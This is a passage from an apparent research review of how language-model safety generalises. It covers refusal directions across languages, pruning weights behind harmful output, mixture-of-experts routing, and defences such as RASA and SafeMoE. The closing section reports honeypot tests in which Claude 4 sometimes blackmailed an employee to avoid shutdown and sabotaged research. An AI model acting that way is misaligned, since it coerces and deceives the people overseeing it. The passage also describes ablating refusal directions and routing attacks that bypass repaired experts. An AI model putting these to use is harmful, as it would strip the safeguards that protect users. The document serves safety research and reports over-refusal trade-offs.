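Comparing languages helps test whether the same mechanism handles very different inputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.9 percent of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5 percent in German, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. When the researchers computed the refusal direction from English prompts alone and removed it while the model read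 other languages, compliance rose steeply in all of them. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90 percent in every language where the model had normally refused. Adding a direction instead reduced compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced it to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

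Although the refusal direction is common to all these languages, the same model refuses much less in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an earlier step, in which the model fails to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They measured how cleanly the two groups separate with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other and has a maximum of 1. In Llama the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the four other languages they scored. But these scores don't explain the differences between the other languages. Yoruba scored higher than German, yet Llama complied with Yoruba prompts over twenty times as often. A second experiment supports the explanation better. Harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse lay between the harmful and harmless clusters, and shifting these prompts' activations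 towards those of refused prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them.

Yoruba was the only language in that study with really scarce data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) tested three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each language, the table gives the share of harmful prompts the model complied with and the silhouette score.

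| Language | Compliance, model unmodified | Compliance, English direction added | Compliance in English after removing this language's direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 99.8% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 93.2% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 5.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 33.2% | 0.065 |

The Belarusian direction also works in English, while the Bashkir one has practically no effect there. The Bashkir direction doesn't work in Bashkir either, where removing it should have raised compliance but lowered it from 88 to 72 percent. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and holds for languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably.

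The failure of the Bashkir direction may reflect how researchers compute such directions more than what the model can do in Bashkir. When the model hardly ever refuses in a language, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts has little to do with refusing. The English direction is a better probe, and adding it more than halved compliance in both Bashkir and Tajik. The later layers can evidently turn it into a refusal in these languages, though much less reliably than in Belarusian. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one, but the two are better aligned five to ten layers later. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss some of what two languages share.

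Ivanova tested one model, on machine translations that no native speaker had checked. The compliance figures in both studies also include every response that isn't a refusal, even useless ones, so they probably overstate the danger in languages that a model handles badly.

### Weights for producing harmful text

A model that doesn't refuse still has to write the harmful answer, and the parts it uses for this may also serve many inputs. To find them, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers and gave every weight the score

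$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

averaged over the answers, where $L$ is the negative log-probability of the answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that the model needs for producing the answer. From the weights with the most negative scores, the researchers dropped any that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They set the remainder to zero, which is known as pruning. The pruned weights came to between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

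They then gave the pruned models a separate set of harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. In the hardest test, which disabled the models' refusals, pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 0.13, but the pruned 32-billion-parameter version still scored 0.46, so the larger model kept much of its ability. Scores on general benchmarks held up, with the largest loss in following instructions. Pruning the same number of random weights of the same size had no effect. The researchers could not use their method to remove trivia knowledge without damaging other abilities, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

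The same weights serve different kinds of harm. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using requests about one kind of harm, excluding any that also involved the kind they planned to test. Weights found with malware requests also mattered for hate speech and instructions on physical harm. The weights seem to matter across languages too. The pruning data was in English, but Llama's average score on requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell from 0.107 to 0.007 after pruning. The model could still refuse in that test, and pruned models refuse more often, so the drop may partly reflect extra refusals.

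Some of these weights also have legitimate uses. Llama refused 2.3 percent of ordinary personal finance questions before pruning and 70.1 percent after. The pruned Qwen models mostly answered, but often apologized first.

The best evidence on whether safety training produces this arrangement comes from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. Orgad and colleagues measured how far they could reduce harmful output, with refusals disabled, before accuracy on trivia questions fell by more than ten percentage points. The reduction was 38.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 94.1 percent after preference training with DPO and 95.6 percent after reinforcement learning. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, it was 39.7 percent. Orgad and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning mostly adds a mechanism that blocks harmful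 output, while preference training reorganises how the model produces it. They may well be right, but the DPO stage also came later and used different data, and only a controlled training run could separate the effects of timing and data from those of the training method.

Orgad and colleagues also ran their method on three abilities related to producing harmful output: refusing a harmful request, explaining why it is harmful, and answering yes or no when asked whether it is. The weights for any two of the four abilities barely overlapped. Their Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either, was always below 0.033. Pruning refusal weights in just five to seven neighbouring layers disabled refusal as fully as pruning them throughout the model, but no band of layers that narrow was enough to disable harmful output. The researchers could remove the ability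 to detect harm from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and leave other abilities largely intact, but they couldn't remove it from Llama without wrecking the model's general language ability.

Their last experiment bears most directly on transfer. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some have traced it to shared "persona features". Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad advice and located the weights behind its bad answers. They then set those weights to zero in the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned model still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. Removing weights located with one kind of bad advice usually also reduced emergent misalignment from training on another kind. Pruning thus blocked much of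 the transfer, which makes the experiment a causal test of whether transfer runs through shared weights, although it concerns bad behaviour rather than good.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, made the stronger claim that the compact set of weights for harmful output explains emergent misalignment. The newer experiments don't support this. Pruning those weights reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than pruning the weights from the bad-advice models did. The evidence that different kinds of harmful answer share a mechanism is good, but it doesn't extend to misbehaviour in general.

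### The search for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that safety has no region of its own, either in a model's weights or in its activations. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with between one and seven billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned model and found the largest directions of the difference. These directions span a subspace, which earlier work had proposed as the seat of safety. They then trained the aligned model further, either on maths problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each new weight change $\Delta$ fell inside the subspace:

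$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\|P\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful training should have changed it more than the maths did. The share was the same for both, and no larger than for a random subspace of the same size.

The part of a change that fell inside the subspace affected behaviour more than an equally large part in a random subspace. It improved the model's maths more after maths training and made the model more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to changes in these directions. They also trained on a mixture of four-fifths maths and one-fifth harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay in the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and the gains in maths. The changes from maths training and harmful training also overlapped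 more with each other than either did with the alignment change. In activation space, two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes less alike than harmful prompts and maths problems.

These results are strong evidence against any defence that filters weight changes through such a subspace. They are weaker evidence against the kind of selective change that Jain and colleagues describe, because the two studies concern opposite sides of the weight matrix. In the usual layout, the projection $P$ acts on the output directions of a weight change, while Jain and colleagues found selectivity in the input directions. Two changes could have the same output directions but respond to completely different inputs, which is why the gradient inner product has a separate factor for each side.

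Ranking directions by size is also a problem because turning a base model into a chat model changes much besides safety, and the largest directions will mostly reflect those other changes. The researchers repeated their tests on models they had trained only on safe responses and got similar results, but those models were also learning the basic task of answering questions.

The test on activations can also miss an important difference. For example, a group of points of the form $(1,x)$ and a group of the form $(-1,x)$, with many values of $x$ in each, both span the whole plane. Their subspaces overlap completely, even though the first coordinate separates the groups perfectly. The refusal direction is a difference of this kind between two averages.

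### Which findings fit together

Most of these results are consistent with each other if recognising a harmful request and responding to it are separate steps. Safety training may teach a model to recognise only a narrow range of harmful requests, while the mechanisms for refusing or for writing the harmful answer work for nearly all requests. Harmful requests in Bashkir would then be like the left-out task tokens. The model can follow both, but their activations lie close to those of harmless inputs, and the model doesn't refuse. Adding the refusal direction from outside skips the recognition step, which would explain why it works to some extent even in Bashkir.

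"Narrow" here means that few inputs trigger the step, not necessarily that few weights carry it out. In Llama, the weights for detecting harm were the hardest to isolate. Answering the question "Is this harmful?" may also be a different process from the check that comes before a refusal, so a model could answer correctly and still fail the check.

The sparse weights that Orgad and colleagues found are also compatible with the absence of a safety subspace. A few thousand weights scattered across a matrix don't have to line up with its largest directions, so one could prune them individually and still find nothing by filtering whole directions.

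Two conflicts remain. Ponkshe and colleagues say that no linear subspace of the activations captures safety-specific behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a single vector that switches refusals on and off in more than a dozen languages. Even if their measurements are sound, they support only the weaker claim that the largest directions aren't specific to safety. The results on side effects also conflict. In the artificial language, strengthening the safety change didn't change how the model handled safe inputs, whereas pruning a far smaller fraction of Llama's weights made it refuse most questions about personal finance. This isn't a strict contradiction, because the interventions differ. But every combination in the artificial language is clearly safe or clearly unsafe, while real requests often fall in between, so safety training is probably less selective in real models than the small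 model suggests.

None of the language studies trained a model, so they provide limited evidence about transfer. Llama's low compliance in German could mean that English safety training carried over, or that Meta's safety data included German. One would expect the common refusal direction in either case. That direction shows that models can refuse many kinds of input, but not that training on one kind teaches them when to refuse another. Even if the model in the ledger example can refuse, it would still make the transfer between two clients' accounts if nothing in its activations marked that transfer as wrong.

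## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can log which experts the router picks for each token and count how many experts two inputs share. Dense models have no equivalent measure. The count leaves out the parts of the network that every token uses, but the experts hold more than 90 percent of the weights in Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMoE, three open models discussed below.

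### How the router picks experts

Let $h$ be the activation vector for a token entering a layer with $N$ experts. The router has a learned vector $r_i$ for each expert and computes a score

$$z_i = r_i\cdot h,\qquad i=1,\dots,N.$$

It keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into gates:

$$g_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{z_j}}\ \text{ for } i\in S,\qquad g_i=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

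The layer then adds $\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(h)$ to the residual stream. With four experts, $k=2$ and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first expert gets a gate of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and the other two compute nothing. Mixtral works this way, as Siddiky (2026) explains in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*. Some models instead apply the exponential formula to all $N$ scores before dropping the low ones, so the remaining gates sum to less than 1.

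In pretraining, developers often add a load-balancing penalty, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally.

### Measuring routing overlap

Suppose a text has $T$ tokens and the router picks expert $i$ for $n_i$ of them. The expert's share of all selections is $p_i=n_i/(Tk)$. One measure of routing overlap is the cosine similarity between the shares for two texts:

$$\text{routing overlap}(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,p'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i'^2}}.$$

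The overlap is 1 when both texts use the experts in the same proportions and 0 when they have no expert in common. In a layer with four experts and $k=2$, a ten-token chat message might use the experts 8, 6, 4 and 2 times, and ten tokens from a ledger might use them 2, 4, 6 and 8 times. The overlap is then $0.20/0.30$, or about 0.67.

This measure comes from *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), which also compares texts by the Jaccard index of their sets of most-used experts. Each set is the smallest that covers a given share of the text's expert selections. At a share of 80 percent, the sets in the example are experts 1 to 3 for one text and 2 to 4 for the other, so the index is 0.5. At 70 percent, they are experts 1 and 2 for one text and 3 and 4 for the other, so the index is zero. A figure for routing overlap therefore means little without the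 measure and the threshold. It also needs a baseline, because load balancing evens out the shares, and two unrelated texts that both use every expert equally would have a cosine of 1.

Neither measure is the pathway overlap defined earlier from gradients, which can be zero or negative even when two inputs share all their experts.

The router is linear, so inputs with similar activations get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this in five models, but found that inputs with very different activations sometimes go to the same experts too. They also found that at the first layer, the word "apple" used many of the same experts in everyday text and in code. It shared fewer experts in later layers, where activations depend more on context.

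A text's subject only partly determines which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. Three researchers ran solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to two different problems by the same model. Something other than the mathematics, perhaps writing style, affected routing about as much as the problem did. Safety examples written by people or by another model may therefore use different experts from the deployed model's own text, even on the same subject.

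Routing on the prompt also does not predict routing during the response. In the later layers of GPT-OSS 20B, the model used nearly identical experts to read a hard exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon, but the routing diverged once it began answering the question. Comparing only the opening prompts could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how much an agent's routing forty steps into a task overlaps with routing in chat.

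### Harmful and harmless prompts in Mixtral

Siddiky gave ten harmless and ten harmful prompts to Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which has 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers. Siddiky counted an expert as shared if its fraction of the selections in its layer differed by less than 0.05 between the two groups of prompts. Perfectly even use would give each expert a fraction of 0.125. Of the 256 experts, 216 were shared, 22 were selected more often for harmless prompts, and 18 were selected more often for harmful ones. Routing was most selective in layers 8 to 15, but only mildly so. No expert there received more than 30 percent of the selections in its layer, and the effective number of experts (the exponential of the entropy of their fractions) never fell below six of eight.

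Each group has ten prompts, so the wording of a few could produce a gap of 0.05. Siddiky also chose the thresholds by inspecting the data.

Siddiky also ranked experts by gradient, meaning how strongly the model's loss on the text depended on the router's weights for each expert. The top ten for harmless prompts and the top ten for harmful ones shared eight experts, all in the last four layers. When Siddiky ranked experts by how often the router picked them, the two lists shared only three. The two kinds of prompt therefore look more alike when experts are ranked by gradient, but this gradient relates to predicting the text rather than to refusing.

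To test whether these differences affect behaviour, Siddiky switched off the five experts that most favoured harmless prompts and tried 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. With five experts chosen by gradient, they fell from 34 to 22. The two starting figures come from separate runs of the same unmodified model, and the gap between them is as large as the first effect. Changes on individual prompts are better evidence. In the first test, 18 prompts went from refusal to compliance and 8 went the other way (p = 0.08 on an exact sign test). In the second, the numbers were 15 and 3 (p = 0.008). Siddiky did not try switching off five random experts, so losing almost any five might disturb refusal. The unmodified Mixtral also refused only a quarter to a third of the harmful prompts, which makes it a poor model for finding a safety mechanism.

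### Many small experts or a few large ones

In other models, routing differs more between harmful and harmless prompts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared how often the router ranked each expert first on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using the last five tokens of each. They computed the entropy of the differences, which is low when a few experts account for most of them. The table gives their results without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), both for the top-ranked expert alone and for all active experts.

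| Model | Active experts per layer | Possible combinations | Weights per expert | Entropy, top expert | Entropy, all active experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 28 | 176 million | 3.17 | 3.15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 25 million | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 6 million | 1.66 | 2.80 |

Mixtral has the highest entropy, even though it has the fewest experts for differences to spread across. In the other two models, a few experts stand out, but much less in counts that include every active expert. The ranking of active experts means little in GPT-OSS, where the first expert's weight is only 1.1 times the fourth's.

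Small experts might specialise more because each one processes fewer tokens and the router can combine them in more ways. If the router uses all experts equally, each expert in Mixtral has to process a quarter of all tokens, whatever their subject, while an OLMoE expert processes an eighth and is 28 times smaller. OLMoE's router can choose from billions of combinations, so it can use one for Python and another for legal French without any single expert having to cover both. Mixtral's router has only 28 pairs to choose from, so unrelated subjects have to share experts.

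*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) found that one expert in the OLMoE model's first layer was active on nearly every token from scientific papers, against 12.5 percent by chance, while Mixtral's larger experts were used almost evenly on every kind of text. However, Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers built its experts from copies of a dense model, which would make them alike whatever their size. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also tentatively suggests this origin. It found that Mixtral keeps nearly the same accuracy with its ten most important experts silenced, and that models with small experts suffer more when experts fail. Mixtral differs from those models in both expert size and starting point, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

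Pretraining seems to settle most of the routing. After 1 percent of OLMoE's pretraining, up to about 60 percent of the router's choices already matched its final ones. Overall expert use also changed little after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Safety examples therefore mostly train the experts that pretraining assigned to them. The more those experts specialise in chat, the more the model in the ledger example depends on layers that every token passes through.

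### Refusal outside the experts

Marbut and colleagues' experiments help estimate how much of refusal those common layers compute. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute refusal directions. When they subtracted a direction computed from a layer's whole output, the three models answered between 66 and 94 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model and the system prompt. They then computed directions from the experts' outputs alone. At the same layer and token position, a single expert's direction recovered 54 percent of the effect on average, and the directions of all the active experts together recovered 61 percent. When the researchers could choose any location, each method recovered 78 percent.

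Marbut and colleagues conclude that part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts, and this part seems to grow when the system prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests. At the fixed location, the share recovered from experts fell from 76 percent without such a prompt to less than half with one. In Mixtral, with the longer of two safety prompts, it fell to 1 percent for a single expert and 10 percent for all of them. They suggest that attention layers carry refusals that depend on instructions in the context, while experts store those learned in training, but they did not test this by isolating the attention layers.

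Even the 78 percent may overstate what the experts contribute. An expert's output depends on what earlier layers computed, so it can contain a refusal signal that those layers produced. The search over locations also covered many more candidates.

Routing statistics were a poor guide to where steering works. An expert can respond to harmful text without contributing much to refusal. How well an expert's direction controlled refusal correlated only weakly with how much more often the router picked that expert on harmful prompts (correlations between −0.35 and 0.32). Experts with large routing differences did significantly better than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS.

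### Repairing an expert or avoiding it

Safety fine-tuning can make a mixture-of-experts model refuse by changing the experts that process a harmful request. It can also change the router, so that the request goes to experts that already tend to refuse.

Suppose a harmful request gives expert A a gate of 0.9 and expert B a gate of 0.1. A's output has a refusal score of −4 and B's has a score of 6, so the total is $0.9\times(-4)+0.1\times6=-3$ and the model complies. Training A until its score is 4 raises the total to 4.2. Training the router to give gates of 0.2 and 0.8 instead raises the total to 4.0 and leaves A unchanged. The two solutions have almost the same training loss. Suppose the same request then appears inside a spreadsheet, and its activations differ enough that the new router gives A a gate of 0.9, as the original router does. The model with the retrained expert scores 4.2 and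 refuses, while the model with the new router scores −3 and complies. The model with the retrained expert could still fail, because its router might send the spreadsheet request to a third expert that training never changed.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary fine-tuning of all weights relies heavily on rerouting. They trained OLMoE to refuse harmful requests disguised with scrambled text, nested fiction or persuasive wording. They then forced the trained model to use the same experts that the original model had used while reading each request. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model rated harmless, for full fine-tuning and for the researchers' own method, RASA.

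| Disguise | Original model | All weights trained | All weights trained, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Between a quarter and a half of the gain from full fine-tuning remained under the old routing, so the fine-tuning had partly repaired the experts too. The drop in Mixtral was similar, at about 0.4.

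The comparison with RASA puts full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Full fine-tuning had moved the routing five to nine times as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, so restoring the old routing disturbed that model much more. Its experts had also trained alongside the new router and might work badly with any other. A separate test that didn't restore the old routing supports the researchers' conclusion. An attack designed to keep harmful requests away from the repaired experts succeeded 60 percent of the time after full fine-tuning and 12 percent after RASA, compared with 85 percent on the original model.

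### Routing-Aware Safety Alignment

RASA tries to repair experts without letting the router absorb the training signal. It repeats these steps for three rounds:

1. Collect pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, where the model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one.
2. For each expert, subtract how often it is active on the plain prompts from how often it is active on the disguised ones, and select the 10 to 15 percent of experts with the largest differences.
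3. Freeze everything else, including the router, and train the selected experts to answer the disguised prompts with varied refusals.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to reduce

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\bar p^{(\ell)}_{\text{plain}}\,\|\,\bar p^{(\ell)}_{\text{disguised}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar p^{(\ell)}$ is the average distribution of routing probabilities in layer $\ell$.

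The fourth step reroutes disguised requests along the routes that plain ones take, but it achieved very little without the third step. With the third step removed, OLMoE's harmlessness on the disguise used in training was 0.18 for scrambled text and 0.08 for nested fiction, no better than before training. With the fourth step removed instead, the figures were 1.00 and 0.90, though in one case the model refused noticeably more harmless questions.

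After training on all three disguises, OLMoE scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on each, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores rose from between 0.04 and 0.09 to 1.00. General abilities stayed about the same, but over-refusal on sensitive-sounding questions rose from 0.17 to 0.24 in OLMoE and from 0.05 to 0.24 in Qwen. Of the two baselines, SteerMoE, which suppresses suspect experts while the model runs, raised scores by at most 0.04, and SafeMoE, described below, by at most 0.08.

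The training transferred well to requests on new subjects but poorly to requests disguised in new ways. Trained only on scrambled text, OLMoE scored 1.00 on a separate set of scrambled harmful requests. It scored 0.18 on nested fiction, up from 0.10, and 0.20 on persuasion, slightly below its score before training. Training on persuasion instead raised the nested fiction score to 0.58 but lowered the score on scrambled text.

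In the paper's appendix, the targeted approach appears to transfer less well than training the same number of randomly chosen experts. After Liang and colleagues trained the random experts on scrambled text, OLMoE scored 0.96 on nested fiction and 0.84 on persuasion. Over-refusal was 0.34, compared with 0.12 for the targeted version. Training all the weights gave 1.00 and 0.98, with over-refusal of 0.72. A model that refuses almost anything sensitive will also refuse unfamiliar attacks, so part of this apparent transfer is indiscriminate refusal. The researchers attribute the success of random experts to changes in routing, but they ran the restoration test only on full fine-tuning and RASA.

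The choice of experts may explain the narrow transfer. During training, between 86 and 96 percent of RASA's selections were in OLMoE's first four layers, where routing depends mostly on the token's identity. Experts picked there may respond more to the wording of a disguise than to the harmful aim behind it. The sets of experts for different disguises had Jaccard indices of 0.31 to 0.38, close to the index of about 0.33 expected for two random sets of 128 experts from the first four layers. Liang and colleagues instead compare these indices with a chance level of 0.07, which assumes that selections could fall anywhere in the model.

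Liang and colleagues also tested whether the selected experts are responsible for the improvement. Restoring those experts' original weights cut harmlessness from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 0.92. That difference is close to guaranteed, because RASA trains only the experts it selects. Copying the repaired experts into the original model, with its router unchanged, is more informative. It raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74, so most of the improvement was in the experts.

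### Keeping the routes fixed

Customers often fine-tune a safety-trained model further for their own purposes, which can undo its safety training. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, propose that in mixture-of-experts models this happens partly because harmful requests stop reaching the experts that handled them safely. They define the routing drift of a harmful prompt $x$ as

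$$d(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{aligned}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(x)\right),$$

where $p$ is the router's distribution over experts at the last token of the prompt, before and after the further fine-tuning. Drift and harmfulness rose together over training in three models, even when the new data was harmless. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because both would rise with the number of training steps whether or not one caused the other.

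SafeMoE is a method for reducing routing drift during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it stores the aligned model's routing for 100 harmful instructions. It then alternates between ordinary fine-tuning, by default for one pass through the data, and steps that reduce the average drift on those instructions across all layers. A temperature setting can concentrate the penalty on the experts with the highest probabilities.

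Kim and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to a separate set of harmful requests.

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62 | 49 | 70 |
| SafeInstr (adds safe examples to the data) | 46 | 11 | 25 |
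| SaLoRA (starts adapters from weights fitted to safe examples) | 24 | 28 | 66 |
| Antidote (removes harmful weights afterwards) | 40 | 18 | 70 |
| SafeDelta (keeps only some of the weight changes) | 13 | 22 | 47 |
| SafeMoE | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The summaries were about as good as after ordinary fine-tuning, and training took roughly 2 percent longer. Kim and colleagues trained five larger models on harmful examples alone, and SafeMoE reduced their rates of unsafe responses from 67–84 percent to 8 percent or less. Penalising drift only in the upper half of OLMoE's layers worked nearly as well as penalising it in every layer.

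It's less certain that routing itself is responsible. Router scores depend on the activations that reach the router, so penalizing routing drift also limits how far those activations can move on harmful prompts. Attention layers and experts use the same activations. Penalizing drift in the activations directly, or changes in the model's refusals to the same 100 instructions, might protect safety just as well, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare SafeMoE with either method.

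SafeMoE and RASA address different situations, so they do not conflict over whether routing should change. SafeMoE preserves refusals that the model already gives, so it has little to preserve on requests that the aligned model answers. This is probably why it did poorly in the tests by Liang and colleagues, where OLMoE's harmlessness on nested fiction rose only from 0.10 to 0.18. If the model in the ledger example never learned to stop before the improper transfer, preserving its routing would not teach it to.

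## Transfer from chat training to agents and new domains

Researchers can check whether chat training makes an agent safe by training a model on one kind of input and testing it on another, without knowing anything about its experts or features. Most of these experiments measure only behaviour, so they show whether safety training transferred but not which parts of the network were involved.

### Claude 4 and the blackmail tests

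The best-documented failure involves Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family in mid-2025. Anthropic tested it in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios where, in this case, the model works as an agent in a company and can protect its goals by acting unethically. In one, it learns from emails that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed the employee. Other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

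Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible explanations for such conduct: Anthropic's behavioural training accidentally rewarded it, training on other tasks produced it as a side effect, or safety training didn't cover situations like these. They now think this gap in safety training is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

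To find a remedy, they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered for safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
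| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop to 15 percent was surprisingly small, because all of the roughly 10,000 transcripts showed an assistant avoiding a trap much like those in the test. Part of the reason may be that the model had written the responses itself. Averaged over everything a model would write in response to a prompt $x$, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

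$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y p(y\mid x)=0.$$

The only training signal then comes from discarding the unsafe responses. If the model already acts safely with probability $P$, the average gradient over its safe responses is

$$\nabla\log P=(1-P)\,\nabla\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

When a model already acts safely with probability $P=0.78$, each training example raises the log-odds of acting safely only 22 percent as much as it would in a model that almost never acted safely.

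Changing the responses worked much better. The researchers generated them with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the model avoided the trap as before but now discussed its ethical obligations. Training on them reduced the misalignment rate to about 3 percent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action alone. That may be right, but the model would also seldom have written these responses without the instructions, and training on unlikely responses gives a stronger signal whatever they contain. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

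The most efficient dataset was the one least similar to the test. In it, the model advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, but the model faces no dilemma itself and takes no actions. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of data similar to the test. The model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on honeypots on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, though.

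Kutasov and colleagues also modified some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, in which users make harmful requests or attempt jailbreaks. They added more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that didn't help in answering the user's message, which they left unchanged. Honeypot scores improved faster when training included these versions than with plain chats alone. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misalignment substantial in the post's introduction, but call the improvement small but significant in the results section. Because they changed the tools and system prompts together, the contribution of the tool definitions is unknown.

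The evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* is behavioural, and Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full mechanistic explanation for several of their findings. In terms of pathways, tool descriptions may activate features that are also active when the model acts as an agent, so that safety training with tools in the context changes what those features lead to. All these gains came from writing new data rather than giving more weight to examples Anthropic already had.

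### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that when safety training doesn't cover an input, the model tends to fall back on its pretraining. On this view, so little of the safety training carries over to the honeypots that the outcome depends on the refusal score from before that training. Pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs, so Claude would treat a honeypot scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and act like the AI in such a story.

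In a test scenario about cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", although the rate was still quite high with its own name. Only the name changed, so this is good evidence that some of the safe behaviour depends on the model seeing itself as Claude. It is weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour comes from when the prompt uses another name.

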